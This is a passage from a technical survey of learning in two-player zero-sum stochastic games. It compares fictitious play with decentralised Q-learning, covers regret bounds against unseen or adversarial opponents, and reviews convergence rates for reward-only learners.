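In this calculation, the fictitious player has two advantages, seeing the opponent's actions and knowing the game. The model-free version of fictitious play has only the first, so it helps separate the effects of the two. In that version, the randomness of the next state matters. After a match, the discounted value of the next state is 0.25 with probability 3/4 and 0.75 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 0.047. A mismatch reverses the two probabilities and gives the same variance.

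A player who knows the transition probabilities avoids this noise. A model-free fictitious player must average it out separately for each pair of actions, which adds about 0.047/(np(1 − p)) to the variance of its gap. For the reward-only learner, the noise raises the variance of a single result from 0.643 to 0.690. If every player keeps plain averages, the variances multiplied by n are as follows.

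| | Heads tried 50% of the time | Heads tried 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the game and sees actions | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Sees actions but must learn the game | 2.76 | 3.56 |
| Sees only its own side | 2.76 | 14.5 |

When tails is rare, a learner that doesn't know the game needs 38% more visits, and one that also can't see the opponent's actions needs about four times as many as that. The first increase is small partly because the two actions fully determine the reward. If rewards were also random, a model-free fictitious player would have to average out that noise too, and it would have as few samples for tails as the reward-only learner.

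### Where rare actions are not the explanation

The tie under even play depends on the payoffs of heads and tails in the example adding up to 1, whatever player 2 does. In two-action games where this sum varies, the reward-only learner's variance under even play is higher than that of a fictitious player who knows the game. The difference is the variance of the sum, divided by n.

This difference can be large. Suppose that heads gives a reward of 11 and tails 10 when player 2 shows heads, and that heads gives 0 and tails −1 when player 2 shows tails. Heads is better by 1 in both cases, so a player who knows the payoffs needs no data to choose it. The difficulty here for a reward-only learner is that it has to find a difference of 1 among rewards that swing by 11, without knowing which swings player 2 caused. With player 2 still at 0.7, its estimate of the gap has a standard error of about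 1 after 100 visits, even if it tries both actions equally often.

The reward-only learner also needs more visits than a fictitious player when there are more than two actions. Suppose both players choose uniformly at random among m objects, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward-only learner then needs m − 1 times as many visits as a fictitious player to compare two of its actions, or nine times as many with ten objects, because it learns only about the action it took, while a fictitious player learns about all of its actions from each opponent action it sees.

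The calculation also assumes a fixed opponent. If player 2 in the running example switches from showing heads 70% of the time to 30%, a reward-only learner can detect the change from its own rewards. Its average reward from heads falls from 0.85 to 0.15, which equals its old estimate for tails, so it starts trying both actions equally often and soon finds that tails is now worth 0.85. In a game where player 2's change improved tails but left heads as it was, the learner's rewards from heads would stay the same, and it might not try tails for a very long time. A player using fictitious play would see the change in player 2's actions whichever action it was playing.

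### Players with different step sizes

The convergence theorems for both methods assume that the two players use the same rule with the same step sizes, though competitors have little reason to agree on either.

Sayin and Cetiner (2021), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, relaxed the assumption about step sizes. Both of their players use two-timescale fictitious play, know the game and see each other's actions, but one may learn faster than the other. In the long run, the slower player's steps are a fraction d_α of the faster player's for beliefs, and a fraction d_β for Q-values. Sayin and Cetiner proved that beliefs and Q-values converge to equilibrium if the discount factor is below d_α × d_β. The discount factor in the running example is 0.5, so one player's steps could be three quarters the size of the other's for both updates, since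 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56.

The discount factor must be low enough to limit the mismatch between the players' estimates, which can grow when they learn at different speeds. This mismatch never arises in a repeated zero-sum game, where beliefs converge for any fixed ratio of step sizes. In Sayin and Cetiner's simulation, the value estimates still reached their equilibrium levels with ratios of 0.9 and 0.95, whose product of 0.855 is only just above the discount factor of 0.8.

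### A fictitious player against a reward-only learner

In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023) allow the two players' learning rules to differ. A player who knows the game sees the opponent's action with a fixed probability at each stage. If they see it, they update the local Q-values of all their own actions, as in fictitious play. Otherwise, they update only the Q-value of the action they played, as in decentralised Q-learning. A probability of 1 gives a form of fictitious play and 0 gives decentralised Q-learning.

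All these players store only local Q-values and state values. A fictitious player who knows the game does not need to store a table of joint-action Q-values, because it can calculate the entries it needs from the rewards, transition probabilities and its value estimates.

One player can use decentralised Q-learning while the other uses fictitious play because, as in a repeated game, their Q-values have the same long-run target whether or not they see each other's actions. The proof can therefore treat both kinds of player alike, apart from the noise.

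In a repeated zero-sum game, any two members of this family converge to equilibrium, or to a smoothed version of it if they use softmax. In a stochastic game, Arslantas and colleagues need a low discount factor. Let d be the limiting ratio of the players' Q-value steps, smaller to larger. If γ is below d/2, the error in each value estimate is eventually at most

(2d + 2γ − 3γd) / ((1 − γ)(d − 2γ))

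times the sum, over the two players, of temperature times the logarithm of the number of actions. A player who uses exact best responses has a temperature of zero and adds nothing to the sum. With equal steps, a discount factor of 0.3 and two actions, a fictitious player of this kind and a reward-only learner at temperature τ would end up within about 4.2τ of the equilibrium values.

Even with equal steps, the theorem requires a discount factor below 1/2, which narrowly excludes the running example. The factor of 2 comes from a part of the proof that lets the players revise their value estimates at unrelated speeds. Arslantas and colleagues note that equal value steps allow tighter bounds. The 2021 proof for two Q-learners, which tracks the sum of the players' estimates directly, appears to extend to mixed pairs with equal steps, but the theorem as stated does not include that case.

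The condition on moving between states also depends on who explores. If both players use softmax, it is enough that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. If one player always plays an exact best response, the softmax player must be able to cause each transition along the way, whatever the other player does.

The theorem does not cover the model-free version of fictitious play. In Arslantas and colleagues' approach, a player who sees the opponent's actions but does not know the game ignores those actions and learns from its own rewards alone. They do this because a player can fill a table of joint actions only if the opponent tries every action, and an opponent who always best-responds may never do so. If that opponent later takes an action for the first time, the player has only its initial guesses for that column of the table. Learning from rewards alone avoids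 this problem because the player's table does not include the opponent's actions.

### A simulation on one game

The papers that introduced the two methods tested them on different games, so their learning curves do not show which method learns faster. Arslantas and colleagues ran several pairings, 30 times each, on a single game with two states, two actions per player, a discount factor of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.002. In every pairing, player 1 knew the game and always saw player 2's actions. Depending on the pairing, player 2 never saw player 1's actions, saw them half the time, or always saw them. When player 2 always saw them, the players also had slightly different step sizes.

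All the average value estimates ended within the theorem's bounds. This is a meaningful test because the bound with equal step sizes is about 0.017, which is small for a game with rewards of up to 1. The estimates converged faster when player 2 saw half of the actions than when it saw none. They varied least between runs when both players saw all the actions.

This ordering fits the variance calculation, but it does not isolate the effect of seeing actions. When player 2 saw an action, it also used its knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities, which its reward-only updates did not use. Some of the gain in speed may therefore come from knowing the game. A cleaner test would add a model-free fictitious player, who sees the actions but does not know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. Sayin and colleagues compared model-based with model-free fictitious play, but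 their players saw all actions in both versions, so their comparison does not show the effect of seeing actions.

### What else a record of actions is good for

A record of the opponent's actions can help a player react to a change in the rewards, even when it does not speed up learning. Suppose that player 1 believes player 2 shows heads 70% of the time in state 1, and learns that a match on tails will now pay 5 instead of 1. With the same continuation values, tails is worth 0.3 × 5.375 − 0.7 × 0.375 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 for heads. A player who has this belief and knows the game can switch to tails at once if it recalculates its Q-values. The small steps of two-timescale fictitious play would adjust them only slowly.

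A reward-only learner still has its old value of 0.15 for tails, and its rewards from heads give no sign of a change. At a temperature of 0.1, it would take about 1,100 visits on average to try tails once, and player 2 would probably show heads on that try. The fictitious player's advantage lasts only until player 2 also adapts.

A record of actions can also reveal patterns over time. Suppose player 2 alternates between heads and tails on successive visits to state 1. Fictitious play counts half of each and so values its own actions equally, and decentralised Q-learning does no better. A player who counted which action followed each of player 2's actions would soon predict every move and earn 1.375 per visit instead of 0.5. In this game, a reward-only player could find the same pattern, because it can work out what player 2 showed from its own last action and reward. It could not do so if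 several of player 2's actions gave the same reward.

A fictitious player near equilibrium can also work out a safe strategy. From the stage payoffs of 1.375 and −0.375 in state 1, it can calculate that mixing evenly guarantees 0.5. A decentralised Q-learner cannot work this out from its two equal Q-values, and the average of its past mixtures is sure to be near equilibrium only if its opponent was learning the same way.

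An opponent who knows a fictitious player's rule and payoffs can still predict its actions, as in matching pennies. A softmax Q-learner samples its actions at random, so even an opponent who reconstructed its whole Q-table would know only the probability of each action.

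## Regret against an arbitrary unseen opponent, 2020–2026

The convergence theorems for decentralised Q-learning apply when the opponent uses the same rule or its strategy settles. A real opponent may instead keep switching strategies, or may know the learner's rule and try to exploit it. Play then need not approach an equilibrium, so researchers study the learner's regret, which is how much it loses relative to some benchmark.

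In the work on this question, the players play K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. At the start of episode k, the learner commits to a policy μ_k and the opponent to ν_k. V(μ, ν) is the learner's expected total reward in one episode. The game is informed if the learner sees the opponent's actions and uninformed if it does not.

The usual benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight, which gives the external regret:

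max_μ Σ_k [ V(μ, ν_k) − V(μ_k, ν_k) ]

A learner with low external regret exploits a weak opponent as well as any fixed policy could have done.

### What the data cannot reveal

In an uninformed game, the learner cannot estimate the transition function, however much data it collects. Suppose that all rewards in state 1 of the running example were zero, so that they gave no clue to player 2's actions. If player 2 mixes evenly, the game stays in state 1 half the time, whether player 1 shows heads or tails. Player 1's data would look the same in a different game where the next state was always a coin toss. If player 2 now switches to always showing heads, player 1 cannot predict from earlier episodes whether showing heads will keep it in state 1 with probability 3/4, as in the first game, or 1/2, as in the second.

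*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that this rules out the simple plan of exploring first, working out the game, and then playing a good policy for the remaining episodes. The paper also proves that no learner, even with unlimited computing power, can achieve low external regret in games of any substantial length.

### The combination lock

Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. Each step after the start has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions, also labelled 0 and 1. At each step, one state is right and the other is wrong. In every episode, the opponent picks the right label at random, separately for each step.

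The combination is a fixed, secret string of bits x_1, …, x_H. In the right state at step h, the learner must play x_h if the state's label is 0 and the opposite action if the label is 1. That action leads to the next right state. After any mistake, the learner passes only through wrong states until the episode ends. The learner receives no reward until the last step, where a right state gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and a wrong state does so with probability 1/2 − ε. The first move leads to a right or a wrong state with equal probability, whatever the learner does.

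The policy that follows the combination earns 1/2 per episode on average, and any other deterministic policy earns 1/2 − ε. Because the opponent redraws the labels, the learner sees a random sequence of zeros and ones whatever it does, so its only useful feedback is the final reward. A policy with one wrong bit does no better than a policy with every bit wrong. The learner in effect faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one of which has a slightly higher average reward.

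The opponent needs only four actions to implement the lock. In wrong states, it uses two actions that keep or flip the label regardless of what the learner does. In right states, it uses the other two, and whether the label flips depends on the learner's action.

By choosing ε to suit the number of episodes, Tian and colleagues showed that every learning algorithm has an external regret of at least order

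min( √(2^H K), K )

in some game of this kind. At H = 20, 2^H is about 1.05 million. For roughly the first million episodes, the minimum is K, so the regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. After 100 million episodes it can still be of order 10 million, or 0.1 per episode. The learner can eventually succeed by treating every deterministic policy as a separate slot machine, but the number of policies is itself exponential in the length of the game.

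This particular lock would be easy to open if the learner could see the opponent's actions, because the opponent acts differently in right and wrong states. The learner could then identify which bit to correct after each mistake. At H = 20, it would need about 40 episodes to find nearly the whole combination.

### Which extra information helps

Seeing the opponent's actions does not solve the problem in general. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, constructed games in which the opponent's action determines the next state. The learner sees the next state anyway, so it learns nothing new from seeing the action. The opponent can choose each state based on everything that has happened so far in the episode, and so imitate an environment with a hidden memory. Such environments can take exponentially many episodes to learn.

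The table gives their results. A Markov policy depends only on the current step and state, while a history-dependent policy can also use earlier events in the episode. S is the number of states and A is the number of action pairs. The upper bounds omit logarithmic factors.

| What the learner sees | Opponent | Benchmark | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Repeats one history-dependent policy | Best Markov policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |
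| Actions | Draws one of H Markov policies at random in each episode | Best Markov policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H)/H |
| Actions, and the opponent's policy after each episode | Any | Best Markov policy | At most of order √(H⁴S²AK) |
| Actions, and the opponent's policy after each episode | Uses only a few policies | Best history-dependent policy | At most of order √K, with a factor that grows with the number of policies |
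| Actions, and the opponent's policy after each episode | Uses exponentially many Markov policies | Best history-dependent policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |

The learner sees both players' actions, so it can learn the transition function. Once the opponent reveals its policy, the learner can therefore estimate how well policies it didn't play would have done against that policy. It then gives more weight to the policies with the best estimated results so far.

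The last row comes from a game with one state and two actions per player, where the learner scores only by matching the opponent's action at the last step. The opponent picks all its actions at random before each episode, so the learner matches the last one half the time. But a policy constructed in hindsight can identify each episode from the opponent's earlier actions and play the matching last action. This policy almost always scores until there have been exponentially many episodes, because few episodes share the same earlier actions before then.

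Even where these bounds are low, achieving them can take too much computation. Liu and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can achieve low external regret in polynomial time. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small known set of Markov policies and reveals its choice after each episode.

Restricting the game can help the learner more than giving it extra observations. Tian and colleagues note that if the opponent influences the rewards but not the transitions, the learner can achieve external regret of order √K without knowing the transition probabilities. This restriction rules out the combination lock, which requires an opponent who controls the learner's next state.

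External regret may also be the wrong measure, because it holds the opponent's policies fixed even though a responsive opponent would have played differently against a different learner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) instead studies policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed policy and the replies that policy would have provoked. If the opponent remembers everything, policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K, because the opponent can punish the learner forever for its first policy. Policy regret can be of order √K if the opponent responds only to a limited number of recent policies, never changes how it responds, and responds similarly to similar policies. The paper assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions.

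### Competing with the minimax value

Tian and colleagues chose a lower benchmark, the minimax value V* of the game. The Nash-value regret is

Σ_k [ V* − V(μ_k, ν_k) ]

Nash-value regret is never larger than external regret, because the learner's minimax policy earns at least V* against every opponent. It can be much smaller. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of K rounds and paper for the second. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, always playing paper earns K/2. A learner who mixes evenly earns 0 on average, so its external regret is K/2 and its Nash-value regret is zero.

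The combination lock is easy under this measure. The opponent can always force the learner into a wrong state, so the minimax value is 1/2 − ε, and the learner earns at least that much by playing at random.

### V-learning

To keep Nash-value regret low, Tian and colleagues adapted V-learning, a method that Bai, Jin and Yu had introduced for games in which both players use it. For each state at each step, the learner keeps one value estimate V(s), which starts high, and an average loss L(s, a) for each of its own actions. On a visit to s it does the following:

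1. It draws an action a with probability μ(a | s), receives reward r and moves to s′.
2. It updates the value estimate: V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) + β ].
3. It moves L(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards [ H − r − V(s′) ] / (μ(a | s) + η), and the average losses of its other actions the same fraction of the way towards zero.
4. It sets its new strategy μ(a | s) in proportion to exp(−η L(s, a) / α).

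The bonus β shrinks as the number of visits grows and keeps the value estimates above the minimax values with high probability. The small number η prevents very large updates after a rare action.

In both V-learning and decentralised Q-learning, the learner stores values only for states and its own actions, divides by the probability of the action it took, and applies a softmax formula. They differ in how fast the learner forgets. Decentralised Q-learning relies on value estimates that change slowly, which is a weakness against an arbitrary opponent because the opponent can change its strategy faster than the estimates adjust.

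Tian and colleagues therefore use the step size α = (GH + 1)/(GH + t) on the t-th visit, where a larger G makes the learner forget faster. Apart from logarithmic factors and a small extra term, the Nash-value regret is at most of order

√(G H⁵ S A K) + KH/G

where S is the largest number of states at any step and A is the learner's number of actions. The first term is the cost of noise, which rises when the learner relies on fewer observations. The second is the cost of outdated estimates. In the original version G is 1, so the second term is proportional to K and the bound is useless. If K is large enough, the best choice of G is (K/(SA))^(1/3)/H, and the bound becomes

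H² (SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3)

With ten steps, ten states per step, two actions and a million episodes, G is about 3.7. The step size on the 100,000th visit to a state is then 0.00038, compared with 0.00011 in the original version and 0.00001 for a plain average.

The bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it also covers a learner facing several opponents, who together may have an enormous number of joint actions. For informed games, Tian and colleagues proved a bound of √(H⁵SABK), where B is the opponent's number of actions, for a Q-learning method with a table of joint actions. This bound grows more slowly with K but starts higher when B is large. If the opponent has ten actions in the game just described, the bound for the learner who sees them stays higher until about 20 million episodes, so even an informed learner may have reason to ignore the opponent's actions.

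### A benchmark that depends on the opponent

The minimax value is a low standard against a weak opponent. If player 2 never changes its policy, player 1 can achieve external regret of order √K, but Tian and colleagues' theorem directly gives only K^(2/3) against the minimax value. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a benchmark that adjusts to the opponent, called the empirical Nash value. It is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the mixed strategies it used there during the K episodes. Empirical Nash-value regret is the learner's loss relative to this value.

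In state 1 of the running example, the stage payoff is 1.375 for a match and −0.375 for a mismatch.

| Player 2's probabilities of heads over all episodes | Empirical Nash value for player 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 only | 0.85 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.675 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5, the minimax value |

If player 2 always uses the same strategy, the benchmark is the value of a best response to it, and the regret is the external regret. In general, empirical Nash-value regret lies between Nash-value regret and external regret. However, its benchmark does not depend on how often the opponent used each strategy. If player 2 showed heads with probability 0.7 in every episode but one, and 0.3 in that one, the benchmark would fall to 0.5.

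The February paper analyses a form of V-learning that Mao and colleagues had proposed for two learners using the same method. For each state, the learner divides its visits into epochs, each longer than the last by a factor of 1 + η. It keeps the state's value estimate fixed during an epoch and starts learning its strategy there afresh at the beginning of the next. If η is large, there are few restarts, but outdated estimates stay in use for longer. Leaving out the dependence on H and the numbers of states and actions, the regret is at most of order

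ηC + √(K/η)

where C measures how much the opponent's strategies differ, over all episodes, from one fixed minimax strategy. C is zero if the opponent never changes. In that case, the method achieves external regret of order √K, answering a question that Tian and colleagues had left open about V-learning.

The learner does not know C, so Liu and colleagues added a rule for restarting the whole method. The learner tracks the difference between its optimistic value estimates and the rewards it has received. If this grows larger than it plausibly could against a fixed opponent, the learner concludes that the opponent has changed and starts again. After a number of such restarts, it also tries a smaller η. The regret is then at most of order

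min( √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) )

where L is one more than the number of times the opponent changes its policy. Over a million episodes, the bound is about 1,400 for an opponent who changes policy once, even if C is large. It is 2,000 for one who changes all the time but only slightly, with C = 1,000. If both C and L are close to a million, it is about 11,000, so the worst case is still of order K^(2/3).

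Liu and colleagues explain that the √K worst-case regret in a 2025 result by Appel and Kosoy is measured against a lower benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent sees the learner's action before choosing its own. In matching pennies this value is −1 instead of 0, so a learner who lost every round would have no regret.

### How old estimates hide new losses

In November, the same four researchers settled the worst case in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They first show why K^(2/3) is a natural barrier for methods like V-learning. They describe the game in terms of losses, which the learner tries to minimise.

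Suppose a learner plays a two-step game in which it reaches the same second-step state in every episode and has only one action there. Over a million episodes, the opponent causes no loss in this state for the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. If the learner's value estimate is a running average, it reaches only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates the learner uses to judge its first-step actions add up to less than 100, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. In a game where another first-step action avoided this state, the learner would have almost no reason to switch to that action.

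Decentralised Q-learning would do even worse here. With the step sizes from Sayin and colleagues' simulations, the Q-value in the second-step state would reflect only about 4% of the new loss after 10,000 visits. The value estimate, which updates more slowly, would reflect about 0.02%.

Forgetting faster reduces the lag but makes the learner keep relearning its strategy from noisy data. If it relies on about W recent episodes, the lag adds about W to its regret, and relearning adds about K/√W. At K = 1,000,000, the two terms are equal when W is 10,000, and each is then 10,000, or K^(2/3).

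Liu and colleagues proved this for the epoch method. For every fixed η up to 1/2, there is a two-step game in which the method's Nash-value regret is at least of order K^(2/3), even though the opponent changes its policy at most once. The theorem does not cover the February version with restarts, whose regret is of order √K against an opponent who changes only once. It also does not cover Tian and colleagues' method, although that method has the same conflict between lag and noise.

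### Candidate value tables

The new algorithm replaces running averages with fixed guesses, stored in candidate value tables. Each table contains a predicted future loss for every state after the first step. The learner starts with every table whose entries lie on a fine grid, so at least one is very close to the empirical Nash values. It gives each table a weight and keeps a mixed strategy for each table and state, suited to that table's predictions.

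After an episode, the learner calculates each table's error at every state it visited:

error = loss received + predicted loss from the next state − predicted loss from this state

A positive error means the table overestimated the state's value. The learner then lowers the table's weight and makes the action it took there less likely under that table. Because it sees only the result of its own action, it divides by that action's probability, much as in V-learning.

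In the two-step example, suppose a table predicts a loss of c from the second-step state. First-step predictions are always zero and the first step has no loss, so the table's error there is c. Once the opponent starts causing losses, the table's error at the second step is 1 − c. For any c, the two errors add up to 1, the actual loss, so they account for all of it even when c is an outdated average.

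The table with the correct values would never have an expected error above zero after the first step if the learner followed that table's minimax strategy, because the table already allows for the worst strategy the opponent uses in each state. Its total expected error over an episode would therefore be at most the benchmark loss, apart from grid rounding. A learner that does nearly as well as this table has low regret.

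The tables imply different strategies. A table that predicts a low loss in some state will steer play towards that state, while other tables predict a high loss there. Averaged over the tables, the errors then no longer add up to the actual loss. The learner corrects for this by mixing the tables' strategies with different weights in different states. It could remove the discrepancy by always following the table with the lowest prediction for the current state, but if that table has a very small overall weight, the updates become too noisy. Before each episode, the learner solves an optimisation problem to balance the discrepancy against the noise. It has to assume the worst possible transitions because it can't see the opponent's actions and so can't rule any transitions out.

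Liu and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-6 to help develop the algorithm and the proof, proved that its empirical Nash-value regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

H^(3/2) S √(AK)

Here S is the total number of states over all steps, and A is the learner's number of actions. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the game and the algorithm and sees the learner's policy for each episode before choosing its own. Its dependence on K and A is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound is H√(SAK), so this bound may be too high by a factor of √(HS).

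For informed games, regret of order √K against the minimax value is established. Low external regret is not established in general, as the 2022 lower bounds of Liu and colleagues show, although the paper's introduction describes it as well established. The November result achieves the same dependence on K against a stronger benchmark, for a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions.

### What the faster rate is worth

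At K = 1,000,000, K^(2/3) is 10,000 and √K is 1,000, so the average regret per episode is 0.01 at the K^(2/3) rate and 0.001 at the √K rate. Halving the average takes eight times as many episodes at the K^(2/3) rate and four times as many at the √K rate.

The other factors in the bounds can outweigh this difference. The table compares the bound for Tian and colleagues' V-learning with the November bound after a million episodes, for a learner with two actions. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

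| Game | V-learning | Candidate tables | Bounds are equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 2 states per step | about 63,000 | about 16,000 | about 250 episodes |
| 10 steps, 10 states per step | about 2.7 million | about 4.5 million | about 20 million episodes |

In the larger game, the new bound is higher until about 20 million episodes, although it applies to a stricter form of regret. Neither bound is very informative at one million episodes of ten steps, since no learner can lose more than 10 million over that many episodes.

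The larger obstacle is computation. The new algorithm must store and update every candidate table, and the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas V-learning needs only a few numbers per state and a short calculation per step. Even in the small game, when K is a million, each of the two second-step states has about a million possible predictions, so there are about 10^12 tables. Liu and colleagues derive a running time that grows like the number of tables to the power 3.5, or about 10^42 operations per episode here. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √K.

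## How fast reward-only learners converge, 2020–2026

If both players in a zero-sum game keep their regret low, their average strategies approach equilibrium. The gap of a pair of strategies is the total the two players could gain by each switching to a best response. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall the classic result that, in games with one state, the gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' external regrets divided by the number of rounds. If each player has a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, the gap is 0.002. Standard methods that use only a player's own rewards have regret of order √T after T rounds, so the gap shrinks at the rate T^(−1/2).

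The current strategies, known as the last iterate, may keep cycling in the meantime. Since 2020, researchers have worked out how soon these strategies reach a small gap when both players run the same rule and see only their own rewards.

### Unequal step sizes and coordinated sampling

In a policy gradient method, a player uses its rewards to estimate how to change its action probabilities to raise its expected payoff, then adjusts them in that direction. If both players do this at the same speed, they can move away from equilibrium. In matching pennies, if players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected payoff is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). With exact gradients and a step size of 0.05, p rises by 0.2(q − 1/2) each round and q falls by 0.2(p − 1/2). The squared distance from the equilibrium, p = q = 1/2, grows by 4% per round and doubles about every 18 rounds.

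In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first presented in 2020), Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich gave the first finite-sample guarantee for independent policy gradient in zero-sum stochastic games. One player takes much smaller steps than the other, and they show that such a difference is necessary. The faster player stays close to a best response, so the slower one in effect learns what works against the worst opponent. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023), Cai, Wei and colleagues note that the proof establishes convergence for only one player's strategy. The players must also agree in advance who learns slowly, which Chen and colleagues consider a form of implicit coordination.

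Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, gave both players the same role. Each player slowly learns a value for each state and updates its strategy with an optimistic gradient step, which treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones and so damps the cycling. The current strategies converge to the set of equilibria, with a gap of order t^(−1/8) after t stages. But the players must coordinate when they collect data and know in advance an upper limit on how long play can take to return to a state.

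### Smoothing the best response twice

Chen and colleagues' 2023 method requires neither unequal roles nor coordinated sampling. For one-state games, it uses the updates of Leslie and Collins's 2003 actor-critic method, with a step size α for the Q-values and a smaller step size β for the stored strategy. The method is "doubly smoothed" because the player computes a softmax instead of an exact best response, then moves the stored strategy only part of the way towards it. Chen and colleagues keep the ratio β/α at a small constant c instead of letting it shrink to zero, as Leslie and Collins do, which makes it possible to prove a convergence rate.

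For stochastic games they add an outer loop:

1. During an inner loop of K stages, each player keeps its value estimates v̂ fixed. It updates its Q-values towards r + γ v̂(s′) and its strategies towards the softmax of those Q-values.
2. At the end of the inner loop, each player replaces v̂(s) in every state with the expected payoff of its current mixture, Σ_a π(a | s) q̂(s, a).
3. The players repeat this for T outer rounds.

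The inner loop approximately solves the stage games, and step 2 approximates a step of Shapley's iteration. In decentralised Q-learning, the value estimates instead change slightly at almost every stage.

### Four errors that affect each other

The proof must track four errors at once because each can increase others. It uses a Lyapunov function for each error and bounds how much that function can change in one step.

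| Error | What shrinks it | What can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the value estimates from the equilibrium values | A factor of γ per outer round | All the other errors, and the temperature |
| Mismatch M, the largest absolute sum of the players' value estimates | A factor of γ per outer round | Errors in the Q-values |
| Smoothed gap of the strategies in the stage games | Each strategy update | Errors in the Q-values, and M |
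| Error E in the Q-values | Each Q-value update | Changes in the strategies, and noise |

The mismatch is the difficult part. After one outer round, the new M is at most γM + 2E. Adding the inequalities for the strategies and the Q-values shows that E is at most a constant times M, plus a term that vanishes as K grows. If that constant is large, M could grow from one outer round to the next.

Chen and colleagues therefore use the bound twice, first to limit the gap in the strategies and then to put that limit back into the inequality for the Q-values. Because the strategies move at a fraction c of the speed of the Q-values, the constant now has a factor of √c. If c is small enough, the mismatch M is multiplied by at most (1 + γ)/2 in each outer round, apart from the vanishing term. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, reducing M a thousandfold then takes about 24 outer rounds.

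In a one-state game, the method needs on the order of 1/ε rounds to bring the expected smoothed gap, which measures distance from the Nash distribution, below ε. In a stochastic game it needs on the order of 1/ε² stages, ignoring logarithmic factors and a lasting bias caused by the softmax. More stages are needed because the squared error in the Q-values falls like 1/K, so the error falls only like 1/√K, and the players copy this error into their value estimates. The number of outer rounds adds only a logarithmic factor.

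### What it costs to remove the bias

These counts are for a fixed temperature τ. In a one-state game where each player has at most m actions, the true gap can exceed the smoothed gap by up to 2τ log m. At τ = 0.1 with two actions, this bound is 0.14, and more data will not reduce it. Chen and colleagues' experiments confirm that a bias generally remains.

To bring the true gap below ε, the player can allow half of ε for the bias and set τ = ε/(4 log m). A softmax player with payoffs between −1 and 1 may then choose a bad action with a probability as low as about exp(−8 log m/ε). With two actions and ε = 0.1, this is 8 × 10^(−25). Chen and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds contains the inverse seventh power of this probability. Without constants, the bound is about 10^173 rounds, and halving ε roughly squares it. So when the target is a Nash equilibrium, the bound grows exponentially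 in 1/ε instead of at the fast rate of 1/ε.

The revised version of the paper fixes this with extra exploration. The player mixes the softmax strategy with a small share τ of uniformly random play, so the strategy it moves towards gives every action a probability of at least τ/m. With this change, an expected gap of ε requires on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples, apart from logarithms, in both one-state and stochastic games. The exponent comes from three requirements on the parameters:

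- The bias is proportional to τ, so τ must be of order ε.
- The noise in the Q-values contributes √α / τ^(3/2), so α must be of order ε⁵.
- The movement of the strategies contributes β / (ατ²), so β must be of order ε⁸.

The effect of the starting strategies takes on the order of 1/β rounds to fade, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds. Halving the gap therefore takes 256 times as many rounds.

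When each player has two actions and the parameters are chosen optimally, the explicit bound for one-state games guarantees an expected gap of 0.1 after about 10^27 rounds. This is far fewer than 10^173 but still useless as a forecast. Chen and colleagues think their bounds are unlikely to be optimal. They also obtain a 1/ε⁸ bound for learning a best response to a fixed opponent, but this is a single-player problem, and a direct analysis should give a much lower count.

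For stochastic games, the theorem requires that under every pair of deterministic policies, play can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through the states with a fixed period. The running example satisfies this condition. Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) needs only one pair of policies with this property.

### Mirror descent with an entropy term

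Cai and colleagues' 2023 method updates each player's strategy without a Q-table. After each round of a one-state game, a player whose strategy x gives action a probability x(a) estimates the loss of every action. For the action it took, the estimate is the loss it received divided by x(a) + β, and for the others it is zero. The player then adds ε log x(a) to each action's estimate, multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η × estimate), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is a form of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods suited to probabilities.

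The added term damps the cycling by making rare actions look better, which pulls the strategy towards even mixing. It depends on log x(a), which is −4.6 for an action with probability 0.01 and −0.7 for one with probability 0.5. An earlier method used this idea but required each player to tell the other the entropy of its strategy. Cai and colleagues showed that the players do not need to exchange this information.

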